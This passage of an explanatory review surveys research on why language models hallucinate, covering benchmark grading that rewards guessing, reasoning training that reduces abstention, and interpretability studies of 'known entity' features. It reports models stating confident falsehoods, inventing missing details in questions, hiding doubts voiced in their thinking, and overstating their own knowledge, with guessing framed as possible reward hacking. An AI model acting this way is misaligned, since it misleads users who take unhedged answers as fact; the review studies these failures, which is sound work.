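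In the other experiment, four leading models each answered a question twice, checked whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, while its errors fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removed about two-thirds of Gemini's errors. The researchers then added a line to each question offering half a point for abstaining, which makes a guess worthwhile only above 50% confidence, just as a one-point penalty for errors would. With this change, the safeguard raised every model's score. Converted to the scale with a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

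These results show which behaviour accuracy scores favour, but not how much of today's guessing exists because developers pursued those scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. Some of the incentives may also come from users' preferences rather than tests. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. If developers train models on such preferences, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

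### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. SWE-bench gives a faulty software repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

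The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, guessing may score higher than admitting ignorance. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, and a grader might see "I don't know" as that kind of reply. A fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

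Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its main score is still accuracy. The calibration figure does not measure hallucination either, because a model that always answered wrongly and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing, but most changes since 2025 have been new measures. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which deducts one point for each error. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists others, including an index by Jackson and colleagues that uses the same penalty. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on that index. Cheng and colleagues run a leaderboard that shows how often models hedge as well as how often they are right.

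Ravikumar argues that the most important benchmarks have not changed, and cites MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which still give no credit for declining to answer. These four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about the tests developers compete on in late 2026. But none of the reforms Ravikumar lists has changed the main score of any of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey.

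Developers may train a model on a benchmark's questions, so that the scoring rule directly rewards guesses, or use the benchmark's scores to choose which version of the model to release. Ravikumar mainly addresses the choice of version, proposing to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and to require calibration figures alongside accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty also has a drawback. Ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty but keep guessing in conversation. Tests that leave the penalty unstated are closer to normal use, but then someone has to decide how much harm each kind of error does.

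### Indifference to truth

A student who guesses in an exam deceives nobody, because the examiner knows that students may guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday has no such warning and will usually take an answer given without caveats as fact. Guessing without saying so is therefore a matter of honesty as well as test scores.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) call such output "bullshit", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech made without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that "hallucination" is the wrong word because the model is indifferent to truth and has not misperceived anything.

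Pretraining fits this description well, because it rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not the text is true. Right-or-wrong grading fits it only partly, because it rewards true answers but scores a false answer the same as an admission of ignorance. Whether a finished model is indifferent to truth depends partly on whether it has any usable signal of its own ignorance, which experiments can test.

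The companies' published standards go beyond accuracy. In its constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none. A model that answers whenever it is 10% confident and a model that waits until it is 95% confident could both be following it.

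### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues mathematically that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training or prompt. If this is right, no change in grading can end hallucination. The paper assumes that each question has exactly one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination.

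The proof uses a technique called diagonalization. It numbers all the models in some class and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A variation makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

In the proof, the correct answers are chosen to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. Both claims in the title of a 2025 reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, can be true.

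Kalai and colleagues use a simple counterexample to argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to any question it can't look up or calculate. If its database is correct, it never states a falsehood.

The two sides disagree largely because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. If a hallucination is instead a falsehood stated as fact, a program that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer never hallucinates, however little it knows. Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that models can't always produce the correct output, but it doesn't show that they must state falsehoods.

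Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that any model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. This implies little, because the calculator can answer sums that nobody listed in advance and goes wrong only in an imaginary world where 3 + 8 is not 11. Xu and colleagues also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive knowledge from an outside source, such as a database.

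Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, extend the argument that hallucination is inevitable to problems that no program can solve in general, such as determining whether a given program will eventually stop. But the model in their theorem can answer only yes or no, so it has no way to abstain. They also argue that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. That is a good reason to expect gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model can still decline to answer questions that fall in those gaps.

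A system can avoid every falsehood by declining every question, so abstention must also be judged by how many questions the system can still answer correctly. Imamura identifies a limit for formal theories covered by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which include ordinary arithmetic. No program that always replies can answer yes to every statement such a theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. If such a program never errs, it must therefore decline some questions that have a definite answer. This is a worst-case result about mathematics, and Imamura draws no conclusion from it about how often chatbots err.

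Ravikumar describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) about systems that always answer and that reason consistently when someone rewords a question. Such a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. The only way to avoid this is to build in the ability to recognise when to say "I don't know".

### Whether a model can tell when it is guessing

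Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that models cannot tell when they do not know an answer. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which must always produce a next word. They say the probabilities it gives to possible next words reflect how common a pattern of text is, not whether the model knows the answer. If so, rewarding a model for declining to answer would teach it to imitate expressions of doubt without knowing when doubt is appropriate.

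Having to produce a next word does little to stop a model from declining, since "I don't know" is also a string of words. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini count against the more serious claim about knowledge. When the model was free to decline, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it attempted far more questions but gained few correct answers. Assuming its results on the questions it had first attempted stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of those it had first declined. This is a rough estimate from two separate runs, but the large gap suggests the model was declining mainly where it would have been wrong.

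Ackermann and Emanuilov's remedy is a separate program, the "Licensing Oracle", which checks each proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the answer fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. Like the database in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample, it avoids falsehoods by allowing only answers that a trusted store of facts supports, so neither system can give a true answer that is missing from its store.

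A model may have some information about what it doesn't know and still not use it well enough. Kalai and colleagues also offered the four leading models 0.75 or 0.9 of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points per error. The models abstained more as the reward rose, but without the safeguard each would have scored higher on SimpleQA by declining every question. Comparing two answers again improved their scores, so the models' repeated answers contained information about likely errors that they did not use in a single reply.

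Better grading can teach a model to use such information, but can't supply it when it's missing. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions in some field right and can't tell which ones. No penalty would lead it to withhold only its wrong answers. If the test sets *t* at 0.75, the model does best to decline every question, which removes the correct answers along with the false ones. If *t* is 0.2, it does best to answer every question, and 70% of its answers will be false.

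## The case for faulty inference, and what longer thinking does

A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, and the way tests are scored helps explain why it answers anyway. Neither explains why it gives a particular false answer, or why it sometimes answers incorrectly when the question contains all the information it needs. Some researchers argue that many hallucinations are faulty inferences, in which the model had usable information but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

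If they are right, thinking before answering should help, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and counted the letters correctly. Researchers have since tested whether thinking also helps with simple factual questions, which leave nothing to work out, and with questions that have no answer. Thinking helps models answer the simple questions, but training models to reason often makes them less likely to respond that a question has no answer.

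### Associations that outweigh the facts

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace false answers to competition between associations. In their main example, the open model Olmo-7B receives a description of a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model names Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

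The unit of their theory is the subsequence, a set of words from the text in their original order but not necessarily side by side. They measure how strongly a subsequence *s* in the prompt is associated with an output *o* as

*Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the output)]*

If the presence of some words raises the chance of "Elton John" from 1% to 10%, the ratio is 10 and Ψ is about 2.3. Assuming that the associations act independently, they add up:

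*log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + the sum of Ψ(o, s) over every subsequence s of the prompt*

When two answers are about equally common overall, the model gives the false one if its associations add up to more than those of the true one. Training favours common patterns, because an association whose words appear often gets larger corrections than one whose words are rare.

The theory covers two situations. In the first, a false association is much stronger than the true one, so the model makes a confident error even if it has stored the right fact. In the second, both associations are weak, as with rare facts, and the model picks almost at random. The second case amounts to missing knowledge, so only the first supports the view that models infer badly from the knowledge they have.

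For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues built a program that searches a prompt for the words most responsible for a falsehood. It makes 512 variants of the prompt by swapping words for similar ones, then assembles the subsequence that most reliably brings the falsehood back. To test the result, they kept a subsequence half as long as the prompt and filled the remaining space with other text, ranging from random words to sentences written by another model. The same falsehood reappeared 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, averaged over seven kinds of task, including biographies, references and computer code. With the best standard method for finding influential words, the figure was 19.8%.

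In one case, researchers gave GPT-4o only a link to a scientific paper and asked for a summary. It described a different, famous paper about a training method called Adam. Fragments of the link still led the model to bring up the Adam paper when the rest of the prompt was gibberish or a story about a cat.

Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could check where its associations came from. A trigger tended to produce a falsehood more often when the two appeared together more often in the training documents (a correlation of 0.72). This is good evidence that word patterns shape which falsehood a model produces, but it doesn't show how often the model had the right answer available. GPT-4o may never have stored which paper the link led to, in which case a strong association only supplied an answer where the model had none.

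### Reused and shortened paths

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, study errors that involve several linked facts. They represent knowledge as a graph, in which people or things are points, relations are links, and a chain of reasoning is a path. They identify two ways a model can leave the correct path, which they call path reuse and path compression.

Path reuse means following a familiar path that the prompt rules out. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a graph of ten points. Each prompt listed some of the links and asked for a route that used only those. Early in training, the model often used links that were in the full graph but not in the prompt. When the researchers trained it on 20% of nearly 4 million examples, it later learned to use only the listed links. With only 0.1%, it never did, even though its prediction error on new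 examples kept falling. The Elton John case looks similar, since a familiar pattern overrides what the prompt states.

In path compression, the model skips steps. If the true chain runs from David to John to Kim, the model links David directly to Kim. Here Dai and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 points divided into communities, and the model had to recall the links from training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on many of the graphs, then declined as training went on. On a graph with 50 communities, it fell from 97% to 85%. The wrong steps most often led to a point three links away, and increasingly to well-connected points. The researchers suggest that points a few steps apart appear together in so many training routes that the model learns to predict the later one directly.

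They also trained models on 80-word stories made from routes among 500 invented people. The models kept more of the intermediate people early in training than at any later point, although their general prediction error stayed low. Models with more layers did no better.

These small models were trained repeatedly on the same closed set of routes, whereas companies train large models on varied text. The experiments show that ordinary next-word training can produce such errors, but not how many of a commercial chatbot's errors arise this way.

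Path compression is also hard to classify as bad inference. A model that has learned to link David directly to Kim has stored a false link in its weights, and it recalls that link when it later states it. The faulty step happened in training, so when a user asks the question, the error looks like one of memory.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An older version of the inference account is "snowballing", which Zhang and colleagues described in 2023. A model commits to a wrong answer and then produces further falsehoods to justify it. Sun and colleagues explain this as another effect of association, in which each repetition of a wrong answer in the text makes the model more likely to give it again.

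Snowballing was easiest to see when chatbots gave an answer first and explained it afterwards. Models that think before answering may notice a mistake before they commit to it, but they still build on text they have already generated. In their benchmark of long conversations, Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. On tasks that required citations, the models also hallucinated more as the conversation went on. On coding tasks they hallucinated less, apparently because the user's requests became narrower.

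### Thinking helps where there is nothing to work out

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking produced large gains even on questions that need little inference, such as where Oasis played their first gig. This suggests that thinking does more than improve inference. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that the model had not stored.

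Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2. The models also became more consistent across repeated attempts, so thinking did not help merely by making their guesses more varied.

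Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. The difference between stored and unstored facts supports this, but it probably exaggerates the effect. A model may already have passed three of the four recall questions about a stored fact and need to improve on just one, while it will usually have failed all four about a fact it never stored. The researchers also acknowledge that a model without a fact may lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer, so inference could explain part of the difference.

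In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how thinking helps. They used three models that can answer with thinking on or off (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B), so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates.

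Their main measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a question is correct. The advantage from thinking persisted up to 100 attempts and often grew. It should have shrunk with more attempts if thinking only made a model favour answers it already gave fairly often. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once.

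SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that require reasoning or several steps. The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more on these than on simple questions, but there were too few labeled questions for a precise comparison.

### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that generating more text might help regardless of its content, because the model does more computation with each word. To test this, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

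The researchers also tried using the filler sentence only once, to check whether thinking mode alone explained the improvement. This helped less than repeating the sentence. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model wrongly answered 2019 without thinking and also failed with a single filler sentence, but it correctly answered 2018 with the long filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler and then declined.

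Real thinking still did better than filler, so its content must matter too. The model's thinking on these questions rarely contained a chain of logic and more often listed candidate answers or recalled facts about the subject. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model. The facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length, even with thinking switched off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full thinking text with a list of facts worked just as well and required far less computation. They call this effect "factual priming".

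Their example is the question "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the tenth king from the list and gave the model the other nine, with thinking off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

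Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to the recalled facts, but their measure gives most weight to success over many attempts. For a single answer, filler may account for more of the benefit. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy with ordinary thinking is 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, meaningless text accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on both sets.

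### When the recalled facts are false

When a model primes itself with facts it generates, some of them may be false. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 thinking traces (the text a model generates while thinking) for each question and had a model with web search check every fact in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces without a false fact ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

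Hard questions alone could produce this pattern, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the traces without them and fitted a line. The slope should be about 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

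This suggests that false facts do some harm, but less than the raw percentages imply. Even the smaller effect is uncertain. A success rate based on as few as ten traces varies a lot by chance, which alone would pull the slope below 1. A false fact may also be a sign that the attempt had started badly, rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

Choosing the better traces still raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified. Keeping only traces that recalled facts raised it from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. This method would be hard to use in a chatbot, because checking the facts requires a web search that could be used to look for the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues see more promise in training that rewards models for recalling true facts as they reason.

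### Training a model to search its memory

Companies have mostly trained models to reason on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether such models also reason well when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models, but slightly lowered mathematics scores in three of the four. The models had apparently learned to reason as well as they could on mathematics without the added instruction, but not on factual recall.

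Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on trivia questions using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Its score on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The gains were smaller on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches (30.7% to 34.9%), and on SimpleQA (3.5% to 4.1%), where the change could be chance. A small model has probably never stored most of the obscure facts in SimpleQA, so better use of memory can't help much there.

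The trained model's thinking was slightly longer, about 107 tokens instead of 94, but it didn't look better reasoned. Often the model just reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt argue that the right thinking for recall is whatever helps the model recall the fact, whether or not it makes sense to a human reader.

Their reward gave full marks for an exact answer, half marks for a reply that contained the answer, and nothing otherwise. So "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer, as on most benchmarks. Their results show that recall improved, but not whether the model also became more likely to guess.

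### Reasoning models that answer too readily

The first prominent sign that reasoning models might hallucinate more came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini (table reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 left about 37% without a right or wrong answer, and o3 only 8%. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it attempted far more questions. The smaller o4-mini was right only 36% of the time. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, attributed this to smaller models knowing less about the world. All three models think before they answer, so the comparison can't show what thinking does.

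*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, for example because they rest on a false premise or omit a necessary detail. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not stated. An answer counts as abstention if it expresses doubt, points out the problem or requests the missing detail.

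Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two open reasoning models, compared with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy on answerable questions. The models often invented the information missing from a question and then solved the completed problem.

The researchers also varied how long the models could think. As they raised one model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, while it abstained just as often on one test and less often on another. The second model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

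The thinking text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Longer thinking can evidently uncover a flaw in the question without changing the answer the user sees.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small models on competition mathematics, rewarding each correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often. One problem asked which number someone had erased from a list, but the researchers had removed a key detail about the list. A model trained in the standard way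 assumed that the list had 18 numbers and confidently gave an answer.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The same Qwen model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. On a small set of harder competition problems, three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to decline at all.

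The new behaviour spread beyond mathematics. On factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, the Qwen model refused 99% of the time, up from 9% with standard training. But the set had no answerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The result shows that reasoning training does not have to make a model less willing to decline, but it does not show that this model declined only when it should.

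### Results by reasoning effort

Most of these experiments used small models or models from early 2025. Fan and colleagues tested newer models, without web search, on questions about legal cases and varied how much thinking each model did. They counted a claim as a hallucination if its cited source did not exist or did not support it.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims (%) | Different references cited | Claims extracted |
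|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 647 | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 798 | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 882 | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 920 | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 734 | 1,184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 895 | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,073 | 1,454 |

GPT-5.2 improved much more than Opus 4.5 overall, but most of its improvement came from switching reasoning on, and Opus has no result without reasoning for comparison. Between low and high effort, GPT-5.2 improved by only 3 points, with a worse result in between, and Opus improved by 1.4. These results suggest that some thinking is better than none, at least for GPT-5.2, but they give little reason to expect much from additional thinking.

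More effort also led both models to cite more references. Longer, more detailed answers contain more claims that could be false, so a user may see as many false claims as before even when the percentage falls. The researchers checked at most five claims per reply, so their totals understate how much the answers grew.

The benefit of thinking varied by subject and model. GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate across four subjects fell from 58.8% to 53.8% with thinking at its default setting, but its rate on medical guidelines rose slightly. DeepSeek's thinking and non-thinking models both averaged about 76%.

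Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure and invented things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that thinking reduced abstention, but the GPT-5.2 result shows that it does not always do so.

### Why thinking can both help and harm

The apparent conflict comes partly from what the experiments measure. Calderon and colleagues did not count refusals, so they could detect better recall but not an increase in guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on questions that a model should decline, where better recall helps little. A model that had become more likely to arrive at an answer could therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second.

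Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra answers replace. The user gains when thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one, but when it turns "I don't know" into an answer, the user gains only if that answer is right. If PersonQA's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o3 was right on 64% of the questions it attempted and o1 on 75%, even though o3 gave more right answers in total.

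The experiments also mix up two causes. Gekhman and colleagues switched thinking on and off in a finished model, which isolates the effect of thinking when the model answers. Shi and colleagues compared models before and after training, which shows the effect of the reward. Changing a tenth of their training problems reversed the loss of abstention in three of the four models, although all of them still thought before answering. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini also both think, but they decline to answer SimpleQA questions at very different rates. Much of the damage attributed to thinking therefore probably comes from training that rewards only answers.

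Thinking may still add a danger of its own, because whatever the model generates while thinking becomes part of the text from which it produces the final answer. Correctly recalling nine kings leads the model to the tenth, but inventing the length of a list of numbers leads it just as smoothly to a definite result. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, each statement adds associations that favour some answer, whether or not the statement is true. The model can therefore build a detailed case for a guess, and a user who sees only the conclusion or a tidy summary of the thinking cannot easily tell.

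### Where recall ends and inference begins

The king of Nepal example shows how hard it is to separate recall failures from reasoning failures. Recalling the list of kings takes memory, and finding the tenth king on it takes counting, which is a simple inference. The model's first answer could be called a recall failure, because the correct name was in its weights, or a reasoning failure, because it didn't take the steps that would have led to that name.

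The filler experiment is even harder to classify. Repeating "Let me think." adds no facts or visible reasoning, yet it turned some wrong answers into right ones. Something useful happened in the model's internal computation, but the text doesn't show whether the model was searching its memory, making inferences or doing both.

For simple factual questions, the evidence suggests that the model has trouble retrieving what it has stored, since thinking helps much more with stored facts than with unstored ones. Faulty inference is a more plausible explanation for errors in which the model overrides or invents part of the question, as with the singer from New York and the list of numbers. Storing more facts would not have prevented those errors, and longer thinking prevents them only if the model acts on the doubts expressed in its reasoning.

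## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Models sometimes express doubt in their thinking, which suggests that they may have some signal that they are guessing. It matters whether they do, because training can teach a model to use such a signal but can't supply one. Some researchers think models know when they are guessing and guess anyway, while others think models often can't tell.

### Early evidence

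*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is an early, much-cited paper whose title states its conclusion. Yona and colleagues cite it among the studies showing that researchers can get well-calibrated confidence scores from language models, and as part of the evidence that post-training makes those scores worse.

Kadotani and colleagues tested whether a model can catch its own falsehoods. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite true sentences to make them false, for example by changing a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland, and then judge both versions. When it answered at once, it caught 22% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged about 4% of the true sentences. When it thought step by step first, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged about 11%. It caught more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment.

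The model wrote these falsehoods on instruction, often about familiar subjects, so they differ from the errors it makes unprompted. When the researchers hid the false word and asked the model to fill the gap, it chose the same word only 3% of the time. A model may easily detect a planted error about a familiar musician but fail to detect that its own answer about an obscure one is wrong.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

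More recent studies look for the signal in a model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of it from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed which others, then tested this diagram by turning features up or down in the original model.

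The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't know the name, and it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Post-training had evidently added something that stops the model from guessing.

The diagram suggests that the model declines to answer by default because the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan instead activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball".

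This arrangement goes wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, while Batson's had not.

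The researchers intervened on these features in several prompts:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" turned up | Does not refuse |
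| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Hallucinates |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known" features turned down a long way | Eventually refuses |

The third result was unexpected, and the changes to the features had to be large compared with their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows one way a hallucination can arise, but not how many arise that way.

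If the account is right, Haiku does have a signal, but it mainly reflects whether the model knows the subject, while the user needs to know whether it knows the particular fact. The two usually go together, since a model that recognises Michael Jordan also knows his sport. But when someone asks an obscure question about a famous person, the model may recognise the name without knowing the answer.

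### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

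One feature responded to known names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to unknown ones such as Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". Both features worked across all four types of subject. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training ended. The "unknown" features responded to these more often than the "known" features did, which fitted the theory, though some of the titles might have appeared in the training text by coincidence.

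Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the smallest Gemma 2 chat model. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's influence from the weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried.

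These features were already present in the base model, before post-training, and they also controlled refusals in the chat model. So pretraining seems to teach the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to link that distinction to refusing to answer. This counts against the view that a system trained only to predict text can have no internal sign of what it does not know.

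A model's statements about its own knowledge don't always reflect the signal. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown player or film, it leaned towards "Yes", although its internal features distinguished known names from unknown ones. Judging the model only by its statements would therefore underestimate the information it has about what it knows.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. They left out every question the model declined, because they wanted to find errors it makes when it could have refused. The best feature in one small chat model also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but a much weaker result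 than the "unknown" feature's near-total control over refusals.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) looked for the signal in single neurons, the basic units of a model's computation. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, measured how much each neuron contributed as the model answered, and trained a simple classifier to predict which answers were false. Training penalised the classifier for every neuron it used, so it kept only the most useful ones. These made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in the six models tested.

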